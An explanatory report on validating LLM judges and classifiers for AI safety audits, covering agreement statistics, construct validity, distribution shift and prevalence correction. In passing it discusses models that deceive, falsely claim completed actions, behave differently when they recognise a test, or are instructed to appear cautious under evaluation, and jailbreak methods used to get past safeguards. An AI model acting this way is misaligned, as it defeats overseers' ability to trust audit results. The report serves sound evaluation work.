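Gemini's perfect score was on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, which a reader can check by looking for the suggestion. Agreement was poorest on whether a reply encouraged or embellished a delusion. For example, one chatbot advised a user who believed that hostile forces were pursuing him to build a "physical or metaphysical barrier". A majority vote of the three judges didn't solve the problem, with a kappa of only 0.34 on embellishment and 0.74 overall, slightly below Gemini's 0.75. An auditor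 looking for replies that embellish delusions needs the figure for that criterion, because the overall figure would be misleading. However, the figures for individual criteria are uncertain, because each is based on only 64 replies.

Huang and colleagues ran a second study to get separate figures. It used 20 replies for each of nine criteria, and two people labelled each reply. The table shows four of the criteria.

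| Criterion | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 and a person | GPT-5.4 and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a human life or body | 95.0% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| Imitates human speech | 75.0% | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| Flatters the user | 90.0% | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| Tries to prolong the conversation | 95.0% | 82.5% | 57.5% |
| All nine criteria | 86.7% | 82.2% | 71.7% |

A vague rubric can't explain the low agreement with the judge on flattery, because people agreed with each other on 18 of the 20 replies. They apparently shared a sense of when praise is excessive that the judges lacked. On imitating human speech, however, Claude matched individual people more often than they matched each other. The auditor should therefore work on the judge for flattery and on the rubric for imitating human speech. Each row covers only 20 replies, so small gaps mean little, but the 20-point difference on flattery is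 harder to dismiss, with a third judge (Gemini 3.1 Pro) also at 65%.

Auditors also need to check whether a classifier's errors tend to be too lenient or too strict. The medical study removed the second half of a user's last message and tested whether the model's response acknowledged that information was missing. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter of the two independent clinicians.

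| Who judged the 50 responses | Share judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Stricter clinician | 52% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |

GPT-5.5 approved 17 responses that the stricter clinician rejected, and rejected only one that the clinician approved. An audit using GPT-5.5 alone would have reported a failure rate of 16%, compared with the 48% this clinician found.

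Whether the judges were too lenient depends on which clinician is right. The two clinicians agreed only moderately (kappa 0.47), and only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the second. Some of the test items were also poor, since 14 of the 33 distinct prompts could still be answered after information was cut from them. But the poor items don't explain the leniency. On clinical questions that really were missing important information, the gap between the judges and the majority of the three human raters grew from 21 to 29 percentage points.

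Requiring all four judges to approve a response produced closer agreement with the stricter clinician's labels than using GPT-5.5 alone (kappa 0.56 versus 0.26). Grok alone did about as well (0.55), so the strictness of the rule probably mattered more than the number of judges. Because the comparison covered eight rules on 50 items, this is only a hypothesis to test in a larger study.

### Plain rubrics and elaborate ones

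When a judge does badly on a criterion, building a more elaborate one may not help. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that giving a model the original rubric in one prompt usually produced lower error than four more elaborate methods. Those methods were having a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, scoring required items one at a time, breaking the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, and using software to optimise the prompt. The study used four sets of texts graded by experts or other people, covering student essays, two kinds of biology task, and HarmBench, a set of chatbot replies to harmful requests.

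The differences were largest on HarmBench, where three people judged each reply and their verdicts were added to give a score from 0 to 3. The figures below are GPT-4.1's average error as a share of the scale.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Plain rubric | 0.098 |
| Weighted sub-criteria | 0.235 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 0.436 |
| Prompt optimised by software | 0.469 |

These results partly reflect how Dev and colleagues carried out each method. With the rewritten rubric, four of the five models had an error of either 0.436 or 0.437. Such different models are unlikely to make equally large errors by chance, so the new wording may have pushed them all towards the same score regardless of the reply. The optimised prompt gave inconsistent results, with an error of 0.469 for GPT-4.1 but 0.116 for its smaller version. Dev and colleagues suspect that the software fitted the prompt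 too closely to the artificial examples used to optimise it.

Scoring the parts of a definition separately probably helps when the parts reflect a decision about what to measure, and much less when a model merely adds detail. This may explain the poor result for sub-criteria, which a model had produced from the finished rubric and an algorithm had weighted using artificial examples. MLCommons, by contrast, split its definition of a harmful reply into two parts with distinct meanings and decided in advance how to combine them.

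Dev and colleagues also compared the plain-rubric judge with non-experts, measuring both against the same expert scores. On the essays, GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than that of three administrative assistants. On one biology task, it did about as well as three research assistants, with no statistically significant difference. It cost less than a thousandth as much. The result supports replacing non-expert graders on tasks like these, but Dev and colleagues still recommend checking a judge against experts before using it. They tested only older models, mostly from OpenAI, so newer ones may cope better with elaborate instructions.

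An auditor can run the same kind of comparison on a small scale by testing the plain rubric and each proposed improvement against one set of blind human labels. The best prompt then needs to be tested on a second set of labels that weren't used to choose it, because when five prompts are compared on 100 items, the best one's lead is usually partly due to luck.

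## Testing whether the score measures the intended construct

A classifier can agree with human raters for the wrong reason. For example, language models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, point out that if 80% of the safe replies in a dataset contain an apology, high agreement with human labels can't show whether a classifier recognises safety or just apologies. A classifier that recognises only apologies would mark blunt refusals as unsafe, and would mark replies that apologise but then help with the dangerous request as safe.

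Collecting more labels of the same sort wouldn't show whether a classifier's score measures the intended construct. Psychologists have the same problem when they measure anxiety or intelligence, and auditors can borrow many of their methods.

### Validation without an answer key

Cronbach and Meehl argue in their classic paper, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), that construct validity matters whenever no outside standard fully defines the quality a test is supposed to measure. Deception has no such standard, because human labels measure it only imperfectly.

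In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, a test score correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs no further explanation. But if a psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can suggest that it measures academic ambition instead. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the test measures ambition, it should correlate with students' career aims and be worse at predicting how much they sweat when their money is threatened. The psychologist tests such predictions until one explanation fits clearly better. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of expected relationships around a construct its "nomological network".

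Before collecting any data, an auditor can write down a few predictions about how a deception score should behave. The score should rise when someone instructs the model to mislead, and it should predict which of the model's claims turn out to be false when someone checks them against the files. It shouldn't change when only the formatting changes.

This approach also allows for a classifier to be more accurate than its raters. People first judged temperature by touch, and early thermometers were credible partly because they agreed with touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent, and physicists developed a theory of why they worked, so people now trust the thermometer when the two disagree. An auditor who blames the raters for a disagreement needs similar independent evidence, such as tool logs that support the classifier's label.

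Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is instead of declaring it valid, and they showed how to set rough limits on that estimate. Suppose an auditor defines deception as unrelated to reply length, but the deception score correlates 0.40 with length. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the variation in the score is irrelevant to deception. If the score also correlates 0.60 with the number of claims inconsistent with the logs, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 36%. The true share would then lie between 36% and 84%, which is a wide range but more informative than "valid" or "not valid".

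### What can go wrong between a transcript and a decision

The psychologist Samuel Messick grouped threats to validity into two kinds. A measure can leave out part of the construct, as when a deception classifier catches false statements but misses true ones chosen to mislead. Its score can also depend on something irrelevant to the construct, such as an apologetic tone.

Michael Kane proposed treating validation as an argument with several steps, each of which needs its own support. For an audit of whether a model falsely claims to have completed actions, the argument might have these four steps.

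| Step | What the auditor infers | How the step could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | This reply falsely claims that a file was saved | The judge reacts to the wording and ignores the log |
| Generalisation | The model does this in 3% of tasks like these | The scenarios are few, or all alike |
| Extrapolation | It does so in 3% of users' real tasks | The model behaves differently when it recognises a test |
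| Decision | The company can release the model | 3% is too high for, say, medical records |

Comparing a classifier with human labels mainly tests whether the scoring step is accurate. A kappa of 0.90 would not show whether the audited model behaves the same way with real users as it does in the audit.

### Five kinds of evidence

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) lists five sources of validity evidence. The examples below apply them to an audit for deception.

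| Source of evidence | Example from an audit |
|---|---|
| Test content | Specialists check whether the scenarios and rubric cover half-truths and omissions as well as plain falsehoods |
| Response processes | The auditor changes the tool log from "save failed" to "save succeeded" and checks that the judge changes its label |
| Internal structure | The auditor checks whether models that make false claims about files also make them about emails and software tests |
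| Relations to other variables | The deception score tracks claims that logs contradict, and doesn't track reply length |
| Consequences of use | A developer that trains a model to lower its score checks whether the model became more honest or merely vaguer |

Response processes, meaning how a judge reaches its label, are particularly difficult to check with LLM judges. The judge's written explanation may not reflect how it reached the label, and Chehbouni and colleagues found that studies reporting benefits from such explanations had not examined whether they were faithful. Changing the log, as in the table, is a better test because it doesn't rely on the explanation.

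Cronbach and Meehl warn that high correlations between the parts of a test support its validity only if the theory of the construct predicts them. For example, if an auditor thinks false claims about files and false claims about emails are separate faults with separate causes, a low correlation between them is no cause for concern.

Early research on LLM judges validated them mostly by correlating their scores with human ratings, which Chehbouni and colleagues call convergent validity. They also report that judges often conflate criteria that are meant to be distinct, such as fluency and relevance. Correlating scores with human ratings one criterion at a time can't expose that fault.

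### Two constructs and two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argue that every score reflects both the construct and the method of measuring it, and that a single correlation can't separate the two. They therefore propose measuring at least two constructs by at least two methods and setting out all the correlations in one table.

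Suppose an LLM judge and a human panel each rate 300 transcripts for deception and for sycophancy. The numbers in this example are invented, and those in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between two independent attempts at the same measurement.

| | Judge: deception | Judge: sycophancy | People: deception | People: sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: deception | (0.95) | | | |
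| Judge: sycophancy | 0.75 | (0.94) | | |
| People: deception | 0.60 | 0.42 | (0.80) | |
| People: sycophancy | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.35 | (0.78) |

The judge's deception score has a correlation of 0.60 with the human one, and many validation reports would stop there. This correlation is well above zero, as Campbell and Fiske require, and higher than the correlations between different constructs measured by different methods (0.40 and 0.42), so the judge's score does contain something specific to deception.

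Campbell and Fiske also require a measure to correlate more strongly with a different method's measure of the same construct than with the same method's measure of a different construct. The judge fails this test because its deception score correlates more strongly with its own sycophancy score (0.75) than with human deception ratings (0.60). Human ratings are noisier, which lowers every correlation that involves them, but the sycophancy correlation is still higher after the usual correction for noise. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities gives 0.79 for sycophancy and 0.69 for the human ratings.

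Human ratings of deception and sycophancy in these transcripts correlate only modestly (0.35), so some of the correlation between the judge's scores probably comes from the judge itself. Both scores may reflect its general impression of each transcript. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and Edward Thorndike suspected it in 1920 when ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. The effect could mislead auditors, because if a developer trained a model to flatter less, its deception score would probably fall even if it lied as often as before.

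A fourth requirement is that the constructs relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method is used. Checking this takes at least three constructs.

Real measurements often look worse than this invented one. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated their classmates and also took a word-association test. The ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13. Campbell and Fiske thought that failing the third requirement was probably typical of research on individual differences, so one failure is no reason to discard a judge, but it does show the auditor which scores to investigate. Scoring each construct in a separate call might weaken the halo. The auditor can also collect transcripts that show one construct without the other, such as honest flattery and blunt lies, and check that the judge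 gives each a high score only on the construct it shows.

### The precedent of automated essay scoring

Test companies have used software to mark essays since the late 1990s, and they developed explicit rules for when it was good enough. The best known come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, summarise the thresholds that became common practice:

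- The software's scores have a weighted kappa or correlation with human scores of at least 0.70.
- This agreement is less than 0.10 below the agreement between two people.
- The average software score differs from the average human score by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

The 0.70 threshold comes from squaring the correlation, which attributes roughly half of the variation in scores to the scoring model and the rest to error. Software can therefore pass even when much of the variation in its scores is unrelated to the human score. The thresholds can also conflict with other measures. Casabianca and colleagues describe an exam question on which the software easily passed, with a weighted kappa of 0.86 and almost no difference in average scores. But its scores reduced the error in predicting a response's "true" human score (the average over many hypothetical raters) by only 25% compared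 with always guessing the overall average.

In 2014 Les Perelman, a critic of essay-scoring software and a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with students on a program that generated grammatical nonsense from a few keywords. Commercial scoring software gave some of these essays high marks. Some of that software agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. In essays by real students, features such as sentence structure and vocabulary go together with good reasoning, so software that measures the features can match graders who care about the reasoning. But it can also give high marks to nonsense that has the features without the reasoning.

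ETS reasonably replied that a trained person also scored every GRE essay, with the software as a check on that person. If the two scores differed too much, another person read the essay. ETS researchers also argued that a student who could produce all the features the software measured, unaided and under exam conditions, would have to be a fairly good writer. ETS later developed a filter to detect generated nonsense.

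In Kane's terms, ETS was defending a particular use of the scores, and its defence of that use is fairly convincing. The same defence is weaker for safety audits. People read only a small fraction of the transcripts that an LLM judge scores, so nobody reviews most of its errors. AI models also learn differently from students. If a developer trains a model on a judge's feedback, the model can generate millions of replies and learn to produce whatever features score well, even if nobody intends to exploit the judge. A similar judge in the audit may then reward the same features.

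Williamson, Xi and Breyer treated agreement as one of several criteria. They also asked whether the software suited the purpose of the test, whether its scores were associated with independent measures, whether the scores generalized across tasks and test forms, and how they affected different groups of people. An auditor who adopts only the 0.70 threshold for agreement leaves these other checks out.

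### Repeatable judges with systematic errors

LLM judges can be extremely consistent and still biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers on three standard benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. In most tasks, a judge saw two replies and chose the better one. The researchers ran the same items three to five times to measure repeatability, and presented each pair in both orders to measure position bias. A judge that ignores position will choose the first reply half the time, because each reply comes first in one of the two orders.

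Two of the 16 judges that took both tests combined near-perfect repeatability with a strong position bias.

| Judge | Repeatability (Krippendorff's alpha) | Position bias (distance from 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 19.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.4 points |

Qwen was the most repeatable judge in the study and also the most biased, choosing one of the two positions about 69% of the time. A team that checked only whether the judges gave the same answer twice would have ranked Qwen first.

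Position bias matters for audits that compare models side by side, and an auditor can mostly cancel it out by running each comparison in both orders. It doesn't arise when a judge labels one transcript at a time. The benchmarks also didn't concern safety, so the useful lesson is the general one about repeatability. Norman and colleagues also found that a judge's rank depends on what the benchmark measures. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether answers are objectively correct. The older worry that judges favor longer replies seems to have faded, at least for this kind of comparison. The correlation between a reply's extra length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges.

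Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant studied LLM safety judgements using 2,303 pairs of replies to prompts about topics such as self-harm and misinformation. Three people labelled each pair. In one test, 11 LLM judges compared a reply with a copy that differed only in an added apology, and a tie counted as the correct answer. GPT-4 Turbo's net preference for the apologetic copy was close to 100%, and GPT-4o's was 83%. Command R had a net preference of 49% for the reply without the apology, and Command R Plus was almost neutral. Judges that agreed better with people were not necessarily more resistant to such features, so an auditor has to test agreement and resistance separately.

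Whether a tie is correct depends on the definition of harm. The MLCommons rubric separates endorsing a dangerous act from enabling it, so an apology might slightly lower a reply's score for endorsement without changing its score for enabling. If a judge must pick the safer of two otherwise identical replies, choosing the apologetic one could then be justified. That justification doesn't apply to a second, more realistic test, in which the judges compared two different models and the researchers added apologies to all of one model's replies. The apologies shifted that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, although its replies gave exactly as much help with dangerous requests as before. Panels of several judges reduced the problem but didn't remove it. All the judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect sizes are out of date, but the test is easy to repeat with a current judge.

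Style can also affect labels for single replies. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of the model's output made safety judges miss up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful replies in the same dataset. A difference that large could easily distort a ranking of models.

These tests check whether a judge's score stays the same when it should. Chen and colleagues, who also tested whether judges respond when the construct changes, found that human labels can depend on surface features too. They built simple predictors that used only surface features of a text, and tried them on five public label sets for comparing replies. The predictors reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, where guessing would give about 50%. RewardBench's designers had tried to stop judges from succeeding by favouring long replies, but as a result the shorter reply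 was correct in 59.7% of pairs. An auditor can run the same check before validating a judge. If length and formatting alone predict the human labels well, a judge's agreement with those labels is weak evidence that it measures the construct.

Two language models can also agree for reasons that people don't share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 25 models describe their own behaviour in a 300-item questionnaire. LLM judges then rated 2,500 samples of the models' writing, and 151 people rated some of the same samples. The correlation between judges and people averaged 0.51 across five traits.

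For the trait Responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions on a questionnaire correlated 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. Someone who validated the judges against the questionnaire alone would have found the result encouraging. Campbell and Fiske would object that the two methods are not independent, since language models produced both sets of scores. With only 25 models, the difference between the correlations is just statistically significant (p = 0.04), so the concern about independence deserves more weight than the specific correlations.

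### What eight safety benchmarks have in common

Internal structure becomes more informative when many models have taken many tests. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study with the UK AI Security Institute, used eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts and up to 192 models. Item response theory comes from educational testing. It treats each model as a test-taker and each prompt as a question, and estimates the probability that a model gives the response the benchmark rewards:

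*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

Here *θ* is the model's level on whatever the benchmark measures, *b* is the prompt's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates models above that difficulty from models below it. A model whose *θ* equals *b* has a 50% chance of passing. If *a* is 2, a model whose *θ* is one unit above *b* has an 88% chance.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate *θ* for each benchmark, then used the 134 models with complete data to look for a smaller number of factors that would explain the correlations between benchmarks. A single "safety" factor explained only 47% of the variation, whereas three factors explained 77%. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at around −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous.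 A model can therefore do better on the first two by refusing more of everything, and an average of all eight benchmarks would partly reward this.

The names of the three factors need more caution. The researchers describe them as summaries of the statistical pattern, not necessarily validated constructs, and they couldn't clearly decide between two factors and three. Comparing the factors with how each benchmark scores replies suggests another reason for doubt.

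| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | LLM judges, one of them fine-tuned |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching against set phrases |

The factors line up with the scoring methods. AdvBench tests refusals of harmful requests, like HarmBench, but it groups with a health benchmark that is also scored by phrase matching. Do-Not-Answer also tests refusals but groups with a truthfulness test. Campbell and Fiske would suspect that some of this structure comes from the scoring methods. There is least reason to suspect this for refusal strictness, because a shared scoring method doesn't readily explain why OR-Bench-Hard runs in the opposite direction. Rescoring all the saved replies with one good judge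 would show which factors remain.

The same statistical model can also shorten a test. About ten prompts, each chosen based on the tested model's earlier answers, were enough to rank models on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard almost as the full benchmark does, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. Any problem with the full benchmark also affects the short version, and the researchers note that the short version doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

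### Models built to differ

A known-groups test checks whether a score separates groups that ought to differ. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a scale of attitudes toward the church, on which church members scored differently from people who never attended. If the groups had scored the same, there would have been serious doubt about whether the scale measured those attitudes.

An auditor can create two groups with a known difference by training or instructing one copy of a model to deceive and leaving another copy alone. The auditor then knows which copy was set up to deceive without asking any raters. Anthropic validated its evaluation tool Bloom partly in this way.

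Perfect separation between the groups can be a sign that the classifier is measuring the wrong thing. Cronbach and Meehl expected scores on a test of attitudes towards the church to match churchgoing only roughly, since some churchgoers dislike the church. Suppose the altered model deceives in 30% of its conversations and the ordinary one in 1%. A classifier that flags every conversation by the altered model and none by the ordinary one separates the groups perfectly, but 70% of the conversations it flags are honest. It has learned to recognise the model, perhaps by a change in style that came with the training. A third copy, trained to write in the new style without deceiving, would reveal this, because the classifier would flag its conversations too.

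Planted behaviour may also be easier to detect than natural behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues created known groups by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which made them look safer than usual. Some models received this instruction for every prompt, and others only for one category of harm or when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers looked for improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy prompts while passing hard ones. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, this method caught at least 80% of the selectively cautious models but only 35% of the uniformly cautious ones. Comparing models with their own earlier results caught 84% of the uniformly cautious ones. The researchers warn that a model following an instruction might be easier to catch than a scheming model that varied its answers to avoid detection.

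Failing a known-groups test is therefore strong evidence against a classifier, while passing is weaker evidence for it. An auditor can make the test harder by planting the behaviour at several rates. If a classifier can tell a 30% deception rate from a 1% rate, but not 3% from 1%, it is unsuitable for confirming that a model rarely deceives.

### Do models have traits to measure?

All these methods come from research on people and may not apply to language models. Psychologists assume that a person has fairly stable traits, which cause similar behaviour in different situations. A language model may have no such traits. Depending on the prompt, it can play a dishonest character in one conversation and a virtuous one in the next.

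There is good evidence that personality tests written for people can fail to measure the intended traits in models. Contreras reviews studies in which models agreed with both a statement and its opposite, or produced nearly opposite profiles when the researchers reworded the prompt. The models' answers also lacked the five-factor structure of human personality. Contreras's own questionnaire, about typical chatbot behaviour such as unnecessary refusals, gave stable, internally consistent results. But the models' descriptions of themselves hardly predicted how people rated their behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.09, so consistent answers to a questionnaire can't establish that a model has the trait.

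Kane's approach avoids much of the objection because it requires people to support only the claims they make. "The model falsely reported saving a file in 3% of these 10,000 tasks" requires accurate scoring but no theory of the model's character. "The model will do this in 3% of similar tasks" also requires a representative sample. Only a claim such as "the model is dishonest" requires evidence of a lasting tendency that appears in many different situations, and an auditor who lacks that evidence can make one of the narrower claims.

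Cronbach and Meehl also allowed for constructs that only summarise behaviours that go together, without a hidden cause. Auditors can still use such a summary to predict behaviour they haven't tested. If "dishonest" covers a model's false claims about files, emails and test results, they would expect the model to also claim falsely that it has read a document. If a test shows otherwise, they have to revise or drop the summary.

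The sceptic's objection to the statistics is stronger. Factor analysis and many significance tests work best with hundreds or thousands of independent test-takers. Contreras had 25 models and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 134. Many of these models, such as different versions of Qwen, come from the same family and had similar training, so the effective samples are smaller than those counts. A narrow claim also protects an auditor only if the decision based on it is equally narrow. A company that measures a model's false reports about files, and then releases the model as "honest" for use in law and medicine, is relying on the broad claim even if its report makes only the narrow one.

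## From a validation sample to audit findings

Suppose raters label 500 short English conversations with one chatbot, and a classifier reaches 90% recall and 95% specificity on them. An auditor then runs the classifier on a newer chatbot's long sessions in Spanish. Nobody has measured its recall or specificity on material like that, so the auditor can't assume either figure still holds.

Distribution shift is a difference between the validation sample and the material the auditor later gives the classifier. Five kinds of shift are common in audits.

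| What changes | Why the classifier's errors may change |
|---|---|
| The audited model | A new model may word its refusals, excuses or lies differently |
| Language | The classifier may miss fine distinctions in a language it learned from little text |
| Topic | Threats of violence are easier to recognise than unsound financial advice |
| Conversation length | A failed save and the false claim about it may be hundreds of messages apart |
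| The classifier's own version | An update may change how it applies the rubric, or whether it answers at all |

Hall and Thompson ran into the last of these when they tested AI models as auditors. They kept their prompt close to one that METR had used a year earlier. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the transcripts, but the newer Opus 5 and Fable 5 refused to. A refusal is easy to notice, but an update that made a classifier slightly more lenient would be much harder to spot without rerunning the classifier on the validation sample.

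Simulated conversations also differ from real ones. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured this difference for Petri audit transcripts with a "realism win rate", which is higher when the transcripts are harder to tell apart from real use. It averaged 4.6% in audits for reward hacking. Giving the auditor agent real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised it to 32.8%. A classifier validated only on the less realistic transcripts might do worse or better on real conversations.

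*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as misbehaviour monitors on 3,010 samples and found that fewer misses generally came with more false alarms. Fine-tuning a monitor on known kinds of misbehaviour improved it, but the gains did not carry over reliably to unfamiliar kinds.

### Four judges and 6,642 human labels

The most pessimistic evidence about shift comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by a team from the Technical University of Munich, Mila and the Université de Montréal. The team sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, using five methods for getting past the models' safeguards. People scored 6,642 of the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted 3 or above as harmful. The team compared these labels with the verdicts of four published safety judges.

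The main comparison used equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges were not much better than that. On replies to unmodified requests, the accuracy of one judge, the HarmBench classifier, ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for Gemma-27B. Moving the cut-off didn't help much. For another judge, JailJudge, the probability of ranking a random harmful reply by Llama above a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the method. Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

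These figures are so low partly because of how the team chose the replies. It first ran a fifth LLM judge, a version of StrongReject, on every reply, and people then labelled only those it had classified as harmful. The team did this because most attempts fail, and labelling thousands of plain refusals would have used up the budget. But this filtering removed nearly all the easy cases and kept the harmless replies that StrongReject had misclassified.

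The effect on accuracy can be large. Suppose a judge correctly labels 900 plain refusals as safe and gets half of another 100 replies right. Its accuracy is 95% on all 1,000 replies and 50% on the difficult 100. The near-chance results therefore measure how well the four judges check StrongReject's flags, and their accuracy on everything the models wrote could be much higher. The sample also can't show how many harmful replies StrongReject missed, because nobody labelled the replies it passed.

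The paper also appears to have swapped two percentages. It lists 1,437 harmful replies as 78% and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The counts are probably right, because the paper says the number of replies fell as the harm score rose. If so, people rejected about 78% of StrongReject's flags in this collection.

Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of harm. The raters counted a reply as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, and a heavily hedged partial answer could also count. A judge built around a stricter definition would disagree with them on any material. The team compared its results with the high agreement reported in earlier work on other samples, so it can't separate the effects of shift, selection and definition. The gap between Llama and Gemma is better evidence of shift, because the rubric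 and filter were the same for both. All four judges date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may do better.

### The same reply in six languages

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested whether a judge gives the same verdict when only the language changes. They translated 356 English pairs of requests and replies into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi with Google Translate, and ran six judges on all six versions. The table shows how consistently four judges decided whether a reply was safe. The percentage is each judge's agreement with itself across languages, and the number in brackets is Krippendorff's alpha.

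| Judge | Regulated advice and automated decisions | Violence, self-harm and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% (0.58) | 93.8% (0.76) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% (0.46) | 94.7% (0.80) |
| Command A | 98.7% (0.09) | 94.6% (0.37) |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% (undefined) | 84.6% (0.50) |

Claude Haiku's verdicts on advice and decisions differed between languages about one time in five. An auditor who used this judge to compare a chatbot's safety in English and Telugu could find a difference that came entirely from the judge. GPT-4o mini's perfect score is no better as evidence. Its alpha was undefined, which happens only when a judge gives every item the same label. GPT-4o mini had also written all the replies.

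The study has no human labels, so it can't show in which language a judge was right. Some of the inconsistency may also come from the translations, since machine translation can soften a warning or make advice sound more certain. An auditor who wants to report results by language therefore needs human labels in each language, preferably on text originally written in it.

### Correcting the flag rate

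If the classifier's error rates do carry over to the audit, the auditor can correct for them. In the invented audit of 10,000 conversations, the classifier flags 6.7%, although only 2% are deceptive. Its flags are a mix of true cases that it catches and honest conversations that it wrongly flags:

raw rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives a formula that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

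prevalence = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With 90% recall and 95% specificity, the corrected rate is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85, or 2.0%. This matches the true rate because both values are known exactly. In a real audit they are estimates, and small errors in specificity change the corrected rate substantially.

| Specificity used in the formula | Corrected deception rate |
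|---|---|
| 97% | 4.3% |
| 95% | 2.0% |
| 94% | 0.8% |
| 93% | Below zero |

The estimate is so sensitive to specificity because almost all the conversations are honest. Each percentage point change in specificity adds or removes nearly 100 false flags, and the audit contains only 200 true cases. Recall matters much less here. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would be 2.3%.

An ordinary validation sample may not measure specificity precisely enough. If a classifier wrongly flags 10 of 200 honest conversations, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity runs from about 91% to 98%. Corrected rates from zero to about 5% would then be plausible. A negative corrected rate means that the classifier flagged fewer conversations than its estimated false-positive rate alone would produce. This is a useful warning that either chance or distribution shift has made that estimate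 wrong for this audit.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the raw rate by the classifier's precision. In the running example this gives 6.7% × 27% = 1.8%. This is slightly too low because the correction removes the 490 false flags without adding back the 20 missed cases. An auditor also can't use the precision measured on a validation sample in which deception was more common than in the audited data.

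### Labelling a random part of the audit itself

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the classifier's results with human labels from the material under audit, so the auditor doesn't have to borrow error rates from an older sample. People label a random subsample of the material, and the auditor calculates the average difference between the human and classifier labels (human minus classifier). The auditor then adds that difference to the share of all the material that the classifier flagged.

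Suppose people label 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations, chosen at random, and the subsample happens to match the full set. They find 20 deceptive conversations. The classifier flags 67, of which 18 are deceptive and 49 honest, so it overstates the rate of deception in the subsample by 4.7 percentage points. Subtracting 4.7 points from the classifier's 6.7% rate for all 10,000 conversations gives a corrected estimate of 2.0%.

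Auditors can adjust a classifier's results using human labels for a random subsample of the conversations being audited. This works even if the model, language or topic has changed since the original validation, because the labels come from the new material. The subsample has to be random because an adjustment based on conversations that look interesting may not apply to the rest. The method also can't correct mistakes that all the raters share.

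The simple version can also be less precise than ignoring the classifier. The people in this example could report only their own count, 20 in 1,000, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. The margin for the prediction-powered estimate is about 1.4 points, because the classifier's false flags outnumber the true cases and add noise. A later version of the method weights the classifier by how well its labels track the human ones. Here the best weight is about 0.27, which reduces the margin to roughly 0.8 points.

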